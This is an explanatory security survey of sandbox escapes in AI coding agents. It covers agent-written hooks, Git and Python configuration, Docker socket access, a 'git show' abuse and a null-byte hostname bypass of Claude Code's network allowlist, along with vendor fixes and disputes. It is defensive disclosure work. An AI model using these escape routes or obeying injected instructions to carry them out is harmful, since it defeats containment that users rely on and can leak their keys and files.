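| Antigravity | The Mac sandbox left risky system features open | Profile that allows by default | Google lowered the severity; Pillar lists no fix |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker | Powerful local service | Fixed in Cursor (GHSA-v4xv-rqh3-w9mc); OpenAI and Google did not treat it as a flaw needing a CVE |
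| Cursor | An editor extension ran a Python program that the agent had replaced | Configuration that acts as code | Fixed (GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c) |
| Cursor | The editor's Git extension obeyed settings that the agent had written | Configuration that acts as code | Fixed in 3.0.0, CVE pending |
| Codex | A "safe" Git command could write files | Command judged by its name | Fixed in 0.95.0, CVE pending |
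| Cursor | The editor ran a hook that the agent had written | Configuration that acts as code | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had written | Configuration that acts as code | Google lowered the severity; Pillar lists no fix |

Two CVE entries for Cursor from August 2026 probably cover the Docker and Python findings. One is about containers with extra privileges, and the other is about altered Python environments.

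The Next Web's headline, *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, best fits the four configuration findings. In the Docker case, the agent sent requests to a service instead of leaving a file for it. The Codex command ran outside the sandbox from the start, and Antigravity's Mac sandbox was itself badly built.

For most of the demonstrations, the researchers typed the instructions to the agent themselves because that is easier to reproduce. They argue that the same instructions would work if the agent read them in a README or a code comment. That is plausible, but they report no success rate for injected text, and neither does Lisichkin's earlier work on Cursor.

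### Profiles that allow by default

Antigravity can confine terminal commands on a Mac with Seatbelt, the system that Cursor uses. A Seatbelt profile can refuse every operation it doesn't explicitly allow, but Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1*, found that Antigravity's profile permitted everything by default. Google's developers therefore had to identify and block each dangerous operation. They missed some, and Lisichkin combined these to get macOS to start a program outside the sandbox.

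When a developer forgets a rule in a profile that refuses by default, a tool stops working and somebody complains. In a profile that permits by default, nobody notices the gap until an attacker finds it. Permitting by default is still appealing because it rarely breaks anything, whereas refusing by default stops ordinary tools from working until developers have found every system service those tools need. Lisichkin warns that this can mean a week of unexplained hangs.

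The attack worked only if Secure Mode was off, the terminal sandbox was on, and commands could run without approval. Secure Mode is Antigravity's strictest setting and is on by default, so a user who never changed the settings was not exposed to this attack. Lisichkin points out that someone who has turned on the sandbox believes it protects them.

### Project configuration that acts as code

**Hooks.** Teams use hooks, the commands that a harness runs at set moments, to check or format code after the agent has worked on it. Cursor also accepted hook settings in Claude Code's format. Cohen (2026), in the post on hooks in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, used this compatibility feature to get a command from the project folder onto the host:

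1. The agent follows an instruction to write two files in the project: a short script, and a settings file that registers the script as a hook for the end of the agent's turn.
2. The sandbox permits both writes, because both files are inside the project.
3. The agent ends its turn with an ordinary message. It never asks to run the script, so Cursor has no command to show the user for approval.
4. Cursor's hook engine, which runs outside the sandbox, reads the settings file and starts the script with the user's permissions.

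Cohen's script opened the Mac's calculator. This was harmless, but it showed that the script ran outside the sandbox, because the same command had returned an error when Cohen ran it inside. An attacker could have used the script to copy the user's keys or install a program that starts again later.

Cohen thinks developers guard a product's own settings but treat support for another product's format as harmless. The hook engine gave a command from Claude Code's settings the same power as one from Cursor's.

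NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* adds that a malicious project could supply the hook settings itself. The attack then works without prompt injection if a user opens the project and lets the agent finish a turn. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.5 and a publication date of 15 June, 74 days after Cursor released the fix in version 3.0.

**Python environments.** A Python environment is a folder that holds a project's libraries and its own link to the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Cursor comes with an extension that runs outside the sandbox, searches the project for these folders, and starts each interpreter to check its version. Lisichkin (2026) found in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 3* that a sandboxed agent could replace the interpreter with a script that would run the attacker's command and then start the real interpreter. The extension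 would still get the version, and the user would see nothing unusual.

The search recognises an environment by the files in it, whatever the folder is called, so blocking the usual folder names would not have fixed this. It looks two levels down from the top of the project. Lisichkin had the planted program record what had started it, and the record showed that the extension ran it from folders named "data_cache" and "build_output". The search runs when the user opens or reloads the project or when the agent creates a new environment, so an attacker did not have to wait for a restart.

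Lisichkin suggests turning off the automatic search or preventing the agent from writing the files that make up an environment. Blocking those writes would disrupt normal work, because creating an environment is usually the first step in installing a Python project. Turning off the search is much less disruptive, since the user can tell the editor which interpreter to use.

**Git settings.** A project's Git settings can name programs for Git to run, including a helper that reports which files have changed so Git doesn't have to scan a large project. Cursor's developers knew about this danger and blocked the agent from writing to the settings file, but only at its usual path, and Git lets a project keep its settings elsewhere.

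In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 4*, Cohen (2026) had the agent create a Git project inside the workspace and put its settings in a folder without the usual name. Cursor's Git extension detected the new project and ran Git to check its status. Git read the settings and started the helper named in them, which ran outside the sandbox.

Cursor had already fixed a similar flaw in version 2.5, before it fixed Cohen's in version 3.0. *Spring 2026 AI Coding Agent Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the earlier flaw, CVE-2026-26268, which involved a bare Git repository, one that keeps Git's data directly in a folder instead of in the usual hidden subfolder. Git supports several ways to arrange its files, and a rule written for one arrangement can miss the others.

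Cohen proposes that the sandbox find out where Git actually keeps a project's settings and protect that location. Cohen also proposes that the Git extension turn off helpers when it first examines a project, or ask the user before trusting a project that has just appeared. A test by the security vendor Grith supports turning off the helper. Grith put a hostile setting in a project and ran `git status` under three configurations. The attacker's program ran with Git's standard configuration and with a protection for bare repositories that Git introduced in 2022, but not when Grith blanked the setting that names the helper.

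The problem affects other coding agents besides Cursor. Grith reports that on 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven coding agents that all relied on the same setting. Four were still unpatched when the research appeared.

**Tasks.** Antigravity is built on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, which lets a project store tasks, or commands for jobs such as building or testing the code. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the agent could leave a task that the editor later ran on the host, even with Secure Mode on. Antigravity's file-writing tools already refused to change several sensitive settings files, but Google had left a gap. The planted command ran only after the user restarted the editor and reopened the project, which slows the attack, though most people restart their editor eventually.

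### Commands judged safe by name

Codex kept a list of commands it considered harmless and, by default, ran them outside the sandbox without approval. For Git commands, it checked only whether the first word after "git" was branch, status, log, diff or show. Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5*, found that this check was insufficient.

The Git command "show" normally displays a saved change, but it also has options that write its output to a file and control the text of that output. By combining these options, an attacker could use a command that looked read-only to replace a project's Git settings and set their own program as the one that displays differences. The next time the agent or the user ran "diff", Git would start that program with the user's permissions.

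Unlike most demonstrations in the series, this one used injected text. The user asked Codex to help with a list of changes and pointed it to outside documentation, where Fogel had planted the instruction. Codex asked for approval before running a download command but not before running the Git command.

The report nearly failed at the first step because the model refused the injected instruction, so Bugcrowd, which handles such reports for OpenAI, could not reproduce the attack. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that what matters is what happens when it complies. He was right to insist, because OpenAI had to repair the list whatever the refusal rate, even though refusals affect how many users an attack will reach.

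OpenAI scored the flaw at 8.6 and fixed it on 4 February 2026, four weeks after Pillar reported it. Codex now inspects the arguments of Git commands and asks for approval unless the whole command is read-only, according to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of the software-security company Mend.io. The entry also shows that "diff" and "log" could write files, as "show" could, and that other options could start programs.

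Checking commands' arguments is better than checking only their names, but somebody has to understand every option of every permitted command, and new versions add options. Fogel also suggests removing Git from the list, which would bring back many approval requests. A compromise would be to run these commands inside the sandbox. Commands such as "status" and "log" need little more than permission to read the project, so a developer would hardly notice the limits.

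In a closely related flaw, Antigravity's file-search tool passed the model's search pattern to an ordinary search program without checking it. If the pattern began with a hyphen, the program read it as an option, and one option made the program run a command on every file it found. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) shows that an agent could write a script in the project and then run it through a search that used this option.

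The search attack worked even with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off. Secure Mode limited shell commands, but Antigravity treated the search as one of its own tools and ran it before applying those limits. Google could fix the immediate flaw by rejecting search patterns that look like options, or by marking where the options end. The more general fix is to confine every tool that starts another program. Google accepted the report on 24 January and marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February 2026. CyberScoop also reported the patch.

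### The Docker socket

Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all used Seatbelt profiles that block access by default, so Lisichkin's attack on Antigravity's profile did not work on them. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, Lisichkin (2026) escaped all three sandboxes through Docker Desktop, the usual program for running containers on a Mac.

Docker consists of a small command-line program and a background service that creates and runs containers. They communicate through a socket, a special file that programs on the same computer use to exchange messages. A program that can connect to the socket can use the service to create a container, give it extra privileges and choose which of the computer's folders it can access. The service treats a request from a sandboxed agent the same as one from the user.

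The background service was running before the agent started, so the agent's Seatbelt profile does not apply to it or to its containers. On a Mac, those containers run in a virtual machine, and Docker Desktop shares the user's files with that machine. Lisichkin had the agent request a container with enough privileges to reach the shared files. From that container, the agent could read and change the user's whole home folder.

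This amounts to control of the host because the home folder holds the user's keys and the startup files that the shell runs. Lisichkin changed one of the startup files, so his command ran outside the sandbox whenever the user opened a terminal. On Linux, the Docker service in a standard installation runs with administrator rights, so someone who controls it can usually change the whole system.

The attack required network access. macOS counts a connection to this kind of socket as a network operation, so a profile that blocks the network also blocks Docker. All three products let users turn on network access, and many users need it because installing a project usually involves downloading packages.

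Lisichkin sent nearly the same report to all three developers. Cursor rated the flaw high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that it hadn't intended this behaviour and paid for the report, but classified it as informational and declined to request a CVE, because the attack depended on the user's configuration. OpenAI said Codex's current permissions deny access to such sockets unless the user allows a particular one. The Gemini CLI team answered that its documentation already describes the risk.

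Techzine reports that the Docker problem is resolved, and The Next Web reports that three vendors had patched their products. The series covers only three vendors, so The Next Web's count would include Google, which makes Gemini CLI. Lisichkin's account doesn't support either report for Gemini CLI.

OpenAI's reasoning is partly sound, since a user who keeps the network blocked is safe from this attack. But someone who turns on network access to download a package would not expect to give access to their home folder as well. Internet access and access to local services should need separate permissions, as OpenAI says they do in its current design. Lisichkin's test of Codex needed only the general network setting, so OpenAI may have added the separation after the version he used.

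Blocking the socket prevents the agent from building or testing projects that run in containers. One alternative is to give the agent a private copy of Docker inside a microVM.

### The dispute over severity

Google said the Antigravity profile attack is difficult to exploit because it needs social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing injected text. It also called the task attack difficult to exploit. Google praised the quality of Pillar's reports but lowered the severity of both attacks. The Next Web says Google patched neither.

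Pillar answers that people routinely use coding agents to read text written by strangers. If an attack is unlikely because the user must first trust a repository, then most attacks in this field are unlikely, including some that vendors have fixed. For example, Google fixed the search-tool flaw within two months and paid a bounty, even though that attack also required the agent to read hostile text.

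Google has a better argument in the different settings the attacks required. The search-tool attack worked with every protection on, while the profile attack needed the user to turn off Secure Mode and turn on automatic command approval. That is a good reason to give the profile attack lower priority, but it doesn't apply to the task attack, which worked in Secure Mode and required only a restart.

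NCC Group, a security consultancy, published a paper on this kind of disagreement eleven days before Pillar's series. Its author, Alex Plaskett, examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex as they run on developers' own machines. Hyrax (2026), a security vendor's blog post, summarises his argument as a warning that the line between intended behaviour and vulnerability is "actively disputed". Coding agents are designed to run commands, so running one is not by itself evidence of a vulnerability.

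Plaskett decides what counts as a vulnerability largely by workspace trust, the step at which a user accepts a project as safe to work on. Mitchell (2026) reports in *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents* that Plaskett counts any code that runs before this step as a vulnerability. After that step, the agent may run code as part of its job, and the main concerns become prompt injection, sandbox escapes and ways around approval. Plaskett treats modes that skip approval as an accepted risk if the vendor documents them.

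By this standard, trusting a repository would not excuse the Antigravity findings. A user who accepts a project permits the agent to work inside the sandbox, but does not permit the project to run code outside it. The Gemini CLI team's answer about Docker is closer to Plaskett's category of documented risk. But a paragraph in the documentation seems a weak defence, because a network setting is not obviously dangerous in the way that a mode for skipping approval is.

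Plaskett also found that vulnerabilities in one agent often turned up in another because their developers had made similar choices. In an example from Fogel's post, Codex had earlier let the model choose a working directory and then used that directory to set the sandbox's limits. Cato Networks reported the same mistake in Cursor in February 2026, as part of DuneSlide.

Neither Google nor Pillar has measured how often injected text would trigger these attacks, so their disagreement about likelihood rests on judgement. Pillar has a commercial interest in a high estimate because it sells a product that watches developers' computers for programs that run files written by an agent. Its report on the seven findings also promotes that product. In November 2026, Pillar announced that the compliance-software company Vanta would acquire it. Cursor's advisories and OpenAI's bounty payments support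 the existence of the flaws, but Pillar's claim that every attack in the series leaves a trace its product can record has no such outside support.

### Protected files, confined helpers and records of authorship

**Protecting configuration files** is the quickest fix. The harness blocks the agent from changing files that can start programs, or requires the user's approval first. Cohen wants the approval request to show both the command and the file it came from, so that users could recognise a hook they never asked for. Anzenna, another security vendor, proposes that the harness run only hooks signed with a key the agent cannot use, which would block any hook the agent wrote.

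Claude Code has defenses against a malicious hook besides the model's own refusals, although Anzenna claims that the refusals are the only one. Mitchell describes permissions and sandboxing in all the products that Plaskett reviewed, and Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from changing hook settings. But that sandbox is off by default and does not cover the file-editing tools, so a user who has turned off approval for edits may have little protection beyond the model's refusals.

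It is hard to make a list of protected files complete. Cursor guarded Git's settings in one location and Antigravity guarded several sensitive files, but in both cases Pillar found one that the developers had missed. Every new extension can add another file that needs protection. Omissions would do less harm if the agent could write only to listed files, but agents need to create new files in unpredictable places. A short list of protected files is still worth having because it stops known attacks with almost no inconvenience to the user.

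**Running helpers under the agent's limits** deals with the cause more directly. If the hook engine had started Cohen's script inside the sandbox, the script could have done only what the agent could already do. This also works for files that nobody thought to protect and hostile files that arrived with the project.

Some helpers would lose very little if they were sandboxed. An extension that checks the Python version needs no network access or write permission, and a Git status request needs slightly more access. Hooks and tasks are harder to confine because developers write them to publish software, send messages or start other programs, and many would stop working inside a sandbox. The harness could confine a hook by default and let the user exempt it after reading it. The limits would also have to apply to every program that uses the project, because confining an extension in Cursor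 doesn't protect a developer who later opens the same folder in another editor or runs Git from an ordinary terminal.

For that reason, a separate virtual machine would not by itself solve the problem either. Lisichkin argues that a sandbox that shares the host's kernel is the wrong kind of protection for agents. His argument applies to his attack on Antigravity's profile, but none of the four configuration findings needed a kernel flaw. If a virtual machine shares the project folder with the host and the user's editor runs on the host, the agent can leave the same files there. The separation works only if the editor's helpers also run in the virtual machine, or if someone reviews the files before they leave it.

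**Recording which files the agent wrote** would let the harness treat those files as untrusted. Cohen and colleagues recommend separate records for files from the user, the repository and the agent. An editor could then run a hook that the user wrote but hold back one that the agent wrote. macOS similarly tags files created by sandboxed programs and refuses to open a tagged application. Lisichkin's attack on Antigravity got around that check, so such a record helps only with the files it covers.

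Records are also easy to lose. If a developer saves the agent's work in Git and a colleague downloads it, the colleague's copy has no tag unless Git carries it over. Many files also contain work by both a person and the agent. An agent that adds one line to a person's build script has changed what the script does, so the harness would have to treat the whole file as the agent's. In a busy project, the agent writes most of the new files, which could produce so many warnings that users stop reading them.

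The harness can stop an attack if it checks the record before it runs a file. A monitoring product that only logs what ran can help a company find out which keys to replace, but an attacker may already have stolen them.

An attacker can avoid all three remedies by having the agent put harmful code in the program the developer asked for, as Liu and colleagues did with Cursor. To limit the damage, the developer has to test the program in a sandbox too, and read the agent's changes before running the program anywhere else.

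## Claude Code's network sandbox and its two allowlist failures

In most of Pillar's attacks, the agent left a file that another program later ran. To steal data, an attacker also has to send it off the computer. Anthropic designed Claude Code's sandbox so that commands can connect only to hosts the user has approved. Between October 2025 and spring 2026, two programming mistakes made it possible for commands to get around this limit for some users.

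### What the sandbox covers

The operating system limits which files Claude Code's shell commands can use and blocks their direct network connections. Anthropic explains that other parts of Claude Code run outside the sandbox.

| Part of Claude Code | In the sandbox? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and the programs they start | Yes | File limits and the network allowlist |
| Tools for reading and editing files | No | Permission rules |
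| Tools for fetching and searching the web | No | Permission rules |
| Local MCP servers, hooks and helper commands | No | Nothing beyond the user's own access |
| Commands the user has exempted | No | Permission rules before they start, nothing afterwards |

The network allowlist therefore doesn't limit the web-fetching tool, so an agent could still leak a password in a web address if the permission rules allow the request. Likewise, hiding a folder from sandboxed commands doesn't stop the file-reading tool from opening it. To put all the tools behind one boundary, the user has to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or sandbox-runtime, the open-source library on which Anthropic built the command sandbox.

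Turning the sandbox on doesn't guarantee that it runs. If a required package is missing on Linux, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, and it always does so on native Windows. A setting makes Claude Code exit instead.

### A permitted connection and a refused one

Suppose the user has allowed a package registry, and the agent runs an installation command.

1. Claude Code starts the command in the sandbox and sets environment variables that give the proxy's address. The proxy runs on the host, outside the sandbox.
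2. The installer reads the variables and asks the proxy to connect to the registry.
3. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the lists of allowed and denied hosts and finds that the user has allowed it.
4. The proxy looks up the numeric address behind the name. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the loopback address.
5. Otherwise, the proxy connects and passes the encrypted traffic along without reading it.

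Version 2.1.284 added the fourth step. Before that, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed domain resolved to. Someone who controlled an allowed domain could have pointed it at a service on the user's own computer, much as in DNS rebinding.

Suppose a script in the package tries to send the user's keys to a host that isn't on the allowlist. If the script goes through the proxy, the connection normally waits while Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it. In auto mode, the model names any extra hosts a command needs before the command runs, and a classifier reviews them together with the command. The proxy then refuses any other unlisted host without asking the user. If the script tries to connect directly, the operating system blocks it, so a program can't get around the allowlist by ignoring the proxy. The drawback is that programs that don't use the proxy, such as most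 database drivers, can't reach even a permitted host.

When the sandbox blocks a connection, Claude Code tells the model which host was blocked, and the model may try to rerun the command outside the sandbox. The user normally has to approve the retry, but a permission rule that already allows the command also approves it. So if a user has allowed a download program to run without repeated prompts, it can also run with no network limit.

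Users can turn off these retries and, since version 2.1.219, can also make the proxy block every unlisted host without prompting the user. Both settings matter most in Claude Code's mode for bypassing permissions, where by default the proxy allows unlisted hosts and retries outside the sandbox run without a prompt. A user who relies on the sandbox to make that mode safe has almost no network protection until they change these settings.

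### Servers started inside the sandbox

A sandbox that filters only outgoing connections could still let an agent open a port to strangers. Claude Code handles this differently on each operating system.

| | Mac, default | Mac, with local binding allowed | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a sandboxed command listen on a port? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can reach the server? | Nobody | Programs on the Mac, and other machines if the server listens on their network | Only programs that the same command started |
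| Can the command connect directly to servers on the host? | No | Yes, to any port on localhost | No |

On a Mac, the `allowLocalBinding` setting controls both listening and connecting, so a developer who turns it on to preview a website also lets sandboxed commands connect to every other local service. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, part of a guide to building agent software, describes the same behaviour in version 0.0.65 of the library and recommends leaving the setting off when a program needs only one connection. Separate permissions for listening and connecting would be safer, and so would an option to restrict servers to the loopback address.

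On Linux, each command runs in its own network namespace, a private set of network addresses with no link to the user's network. Even a server that listens on 0.0.0.0 there is unreachable from other machines. An injected instruction to use that address would expose nothing as long as the command stayed in the sandbox. The local binding setting has no effect on Linux.

To open such a server in a browser, the developer can exempt its start command from the sandbox. Claude Code compares the text of the whole request with its list of exemptions, so the agent can't run a second command outside the sandbox by attaching it to an exempted one. But many projects define the start command in a file in the project folder, and an agent that can edit that file can change what the exempted command does.

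A safer way to preview a site is to run the whole agent in a container and publish the port only on 127.0.0.1. The browser can then reach the server while the container's limits still apply.

Users can also let sandboxed commands reach a server on the host through the proxy. Adding localhost to the allowlist lets commands that use the proxy reach every localhost port, so listing one address and port is better. This would keep the agent away from unprotected local servers, such as the one in early versions of OpenCode.

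### An empty allowlist that allowed everything

The first failure affected people who wanted no network access. According to the sandbox-runtime documentation, an empty allowlist would block every connection, but it instead let commands connect to any server on the internet.

The code started the filtering proxy and restricted the network only if the allowlist contained at least one host. Skipping the proxy made sense for an empty list, because no proxy is needed when every connection is forbidden. But the same check also turned off the network restriction, so the strictest setting left the network completely unrestricted.

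Anthropic fixed this by making the library restrict the network whenever the user has configured it, and start the proxy only if there are hosts to allow. The fix came out in version 0.0.16 of the library and reached Claude Code in version 2.0.55 on 26 November 2025. A test that connections are blocked when the allowlist is empty would have revealed the mistake.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) describes the flaw as affecting any policy that did not configure allowed domains, which could also include people who turned on the sandbox without making an allowlist. It is unclear whether Claude Code's approval prompts protected them.

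INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists a severity score of 1.8 out of 10. The low score is partly justified, because the flaw doesn't let an outsider into the computer and an attacker first has to get code running in the sandbox. But the sandbox is meant to limit what such code can do, so the score is a poor guide for someone who lets an agent read strangers' text and relies on an empty allowlist to protect their keys.

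The advisory credits the GitHub user bendrucker. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, independently reported the same flaw a few days later and then found the second one.

### One hostname read in two ways

The second failure affected allowlists with wildcards. A wildcard lets a user allow every host under a domain with one entry. The proxy checks the end of the requested hostname against that entry.

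The flaw involved SOCKS5, one of the two protocols that sandboxed programs can use to send requests to the proxy. As SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* explains, an attacker could send the name of their host followed by a null byte (a character with the value zero) and an ending that matched the wildcard. The filter checked the whole name and approved it because the ending was permitted. The operating system's name lookup treated the null byte as the end of the text, so the proxy connected to the attacker's host.

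Vite's file-reading flaw had a similar cause, since two parts of the program interpreted the same request differently. A proxy can prevent this mismatch by rejecting hostnames that contain invalid characters. It should also use the same value for the check and the lookup.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed a program in the sandbox to send the malformed name. Injected text could get an agent to write and run one. The program could then send out anything the sandbox let it read, which by default included most of the user's files. *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) lists cloud and GitHub credentials and companies' internal services among the things at risk.

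According to Guan, the flaw was present from version 2.0.24, the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025, to version 2.1.89. In April 2026, Anthropic added a list of denied hosts that takes priority over wildcards, according to its *Changelog*. The list lets users make exceptions to a broad entry, but it would have been a poor defence against this flaw because users can't list every server an attacker might rent.

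### Whether the sandbox ever worked

For some users, Guan is right that the two failures overlapped so that the network sandbox never worked between its release and version 2.1.90. This isn't true for all users, because the flaws affected different allowlists.

| Network allowlist | 20 October to 26 November 2025 | From then until the second fix |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Commands could connect anywhere | Neither flaw applied |
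| Exact hostnames only | Neither flaw applied | Neither flaw applied |
| At least one wildcard | An attacker could connect anywhere with a malformed name | An attacker could connect anywhere with a malformed name |

Neither flaw affected a user whose allowlist contained only exact hostnames. The list was not empty, so the proxy and the network restriction were on. The malformed name also failed, because the extra text in front of the permitted host kept it from matching exactly. The proxy still lacked the check for local addresses that was added later.

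Lyons quotes Guan making a narrower claim, that the network boundary did not exist for people who had a wildcard in their allowlist and credentials on the machine. This is closer to the evidence, but with a wildcard the boundary still blocked ordinary connections to unlisted hosts and failed only against a program that sent the malformed name. With an empty allowlist, any program could connect anywhere without using a malformed name.

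Neither flaw removed the limits on writing files, so a sandboxed command still could not have changed, for example, the user's shell startup files. Those limits gave little protection against data theft, since sandboxed commands could read most files on the computer.

Guan advises treating the affected period as a possible data leak. Replacing keys is a reasonable precaution for anyone who had a wildcard in the allowlist, kept keys on the machine and let the agent read text written by strangers. SecurityWeek and Lyons report no real attack that used either flaw, so the evidence shows only that data could have leaked.

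### The dispute over silent fixes

Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its security team had found and fixed the hostname flaw before Guan reported it. It added the fix to the public sandbox-runtime code on 27 March 2026 and released it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan's report arrived on 3 April, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate.

Guan names 2.1.90 as the first fixed version. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic quickly withdrew version 2.1.88 after accidentally including material that revealed Claude Code's source code. This may explain the difference if Guan tested only versions that were still available, but that is a guess. Users no longer need to know which version came first to choose a safe one, since Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists version 2.1.335 by early December 2026.

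Guan told Lyons that he did not dispute Anthropic's timeline. He complained that Anthropic had published no advisory, no CVE for Claude Code and no mention of the flaw in its release notes. Anthropic replied that anyone could view the public change to the code.

The release notes support Guan's complaint. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.88* lists dozens of changes, including a fix for microphone permission on some Macs, but nothing about the network sandbox. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90* doesn't mention the flaw either, although it lists fixes for ways around PowerShell permission checks, so Anthropic was evidently willing to describe some security fixes there.

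For the first flaw, Anthropic published a CVE for sandbox-runtime but not for Claude Code, reasoning that the mistake was in the library. This is a normal way to identify a flaw's origin. But people can use Claude Code without knowing that the library exists, so a company that searched only for Claude Code advisories could have missed the flaw. Anthropic could have also published an advisory for Claude Code that pointed to the same CVE.

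A public code change is a poor substitute for a warning. Attackers can study the change to find the flaw, while most users won't read it. Users who install the fix also don't learn that their earlier settings failed, so they have no reason to check old network logs or replace keys. Guan accepts that companies may differ on when to assign a CVE, but says they must publish an advisory. That seems right for a flaw that disabled a protection the user had deliberately configured.

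Guan also told Lyons that "shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one." This goes too far as a general rule, because an imperfect sandbox can still block many attacks and accidents. The claim is stronger for Claude Code's auto-allow mode, which runs most sandboxed commands without asking the user. People who chose that mode gave up a chance to stop a suspicious command and relied instead on a network limit that may not have worked.

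### What a correct proxy cannot stop

**Permitted hosts.** The proxy checks only which host a command connects to, so a command can still send secrets to a permitted site such as GitHub. A shorter allowlist reduces this risk, but an agent that publishes code must be able to send data to at least one host.

By default, the sandbox's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it has to trust the hostname that the program gives it. In domain fronting, a program names a permitted host when it opens the connection, then asks for a different site inside the encrypted request. This can work if the same provider serves both sites. Anthropic acknowledges the risk and suggests that people who need stronger protection use a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

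Claude Code's domain lists and local-address check don't apply to traffic sent through a custom proxy, so the custom proxy has to provide those checks. Claude Code also has separate proxy settings for ordinary web traffic and SOCKS traffic. If the user replaces only one of the two proxies, a command can use whichever is less strict.

Claude Code has an experimental option to decrypt traffic in its own proxy. The option doesn't filter the contents, but it lets the proxy hide credentials from sandboxed commands. A command receives a placeholder instead of a real password or key, and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved hosts, so leaking the placeholder reveals nothing useful. The user has to list the credentials to protect. On a Mac, this works for environment variables but not for credential files, which Claude Code blocks instead.

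This method is better than hiding a key, because the agent can still use the service that needs it. But it doesn't stop the agent from misusing that service. An agent that can authenticate to GitHub without seeing the key may still be able to delete a project or publish private code.

Messages sent through local Unix sockets, such as Docker's, bypass the network proxy. Permission to use Docker's socket can undo the whole sandbox, as Pillar found with other agents. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional component to block these sockets, so users who haven't installed it may be less protected than they expect.

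Some ordinary tasks, such as signing a code change with a key held by another program, need a socket. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* explains that users can permit one named socket on a Mac, but on Linux the setting that lifts the block opens every socket visible inside the sandbox. Running only the signing command outside the sandbox may be safer, if the user checks what it will sign.

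A repository can include Claude Code settings that loosen the sandbox, for example by exempting commands, which then bypass even a correct proxy. Since version 2.1.285, Claude Code ignores such settings if an administrator has required the sandbox. For other users, it is safer to check a stranger's project for them before starting the agent.

### Codex's network defaults

OpenAI's Codex has a stricter default and gives commands no network access. *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version can use the network to install a project's specified dependencies, but disconnects before the agent starts work unless the user allows access. It also removes the secrets used during setup.

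In Codex, a local user can turn on network access with one setting, but this doesn't turn on the filtering proxy, so commands can connect to any outside host. Users who want an allowlist also have to enable the proxy and add the hosts they need. With the proxy on, an empty list blocks every outside host. An empty list should have done the same in Claude Code in autumn 2025.

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes newer permission profiles, still in testing in July 2026, that also leave the network off by default. Their proxy blocks local addresses unless the user permits them, even when an allowed hostname resolves to one. OpenAI warns that a hostname's address could still change between the check and the connection, and recommends an additional network filter for users who expect this kind of attack.

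Codex's default is safer for a task that needs no downloads, because there is no allowlist to get wrong. If a task needs one package registry, Claude Code's approval of individual hosts is safer than turning on Codex's network access without its proxy. The safest Codex setup for that task allows only the registry and keeps the block on local addresses.

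## Docker Sandboxes, a virtual machine for each agent

Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't restrict the agent's file tools, hooks or MCP servers. Docker Sandboxes instead runs the agent and nearly everything it starts in a microVM. It works with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents. Most claims about its security come from Docker. Outside researchers have found flaws in individual parts, but their work doesn't amount to an independent test of the whole product.

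### Why Docker moved from containers to microVMs

Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) introduced the first preview of Docker Sandboxes on 25 November 2025. That version ran each agent in a container inside Docker Desktop's virtual machine, alongside the developer's other containers. All the containers shared one kernel, so an agent that exploited a kernel flaw could have reached the others. In the same post, Docker announced that it would give each agent its own microVM, to add a layer of defence and to let agents run containers safely.

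A coding agent is harder to sandbox when it has to run containers itself. It may need a Docker service to start a database for a test or build the image that a company will deploy. If the agent's container can use the host's Docker socket, the agent can take over the host, as Lisichkin showed with Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The usual alternative is to run another Docker service inside the container, but this normally requires privileged mode, which removes most of the barriers between the container and the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the agent's Docker service can have full control of that kernel without controlling the host's.

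Docker's president, Mark Cavage, gave another reason in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*. He argued that containers are meant to stay unchanged once they are running, while an agent begins by installing packages and editing files. This argument is weaker, because a container can allow both. Docker also objected that operating-system rules lead to constant permission prompts, but Cursor's sandbox reduced interruptions, which suggests otherwise.

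### The parts of a sandbox

Each sandbox has its own Linux kernel, file system and Docker service. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that the agent can use administrator rights inside the virtual machine, so it can install anything and change any system setting there. Docker relies on the virtual machine's boundary to protect the host.

The sandbox has no direct route to the internet. A proxy on the host receives every outgoing TCP connection, the kind that web browsing and SSH logins use, and refuses it unless a rule allows the destination. According to Docker's *Default security posture*, Docker blocks UDP traffic unless the user enables an experimental feature and adds rules for it, and always blocks ICMP, which network tests such as ping use. Sandboxes can't connect directly to each other.

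What is "refused by default" depends on the rules a user starts with. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), an essay by a member of its Captains programme for outside experts, describes three choices at first login: allow almost every public host, allow common development sites, or allow nothing until the user adds a rule. Docker warns that the default list contains broad entries, including one that covers many unrelated Google services.

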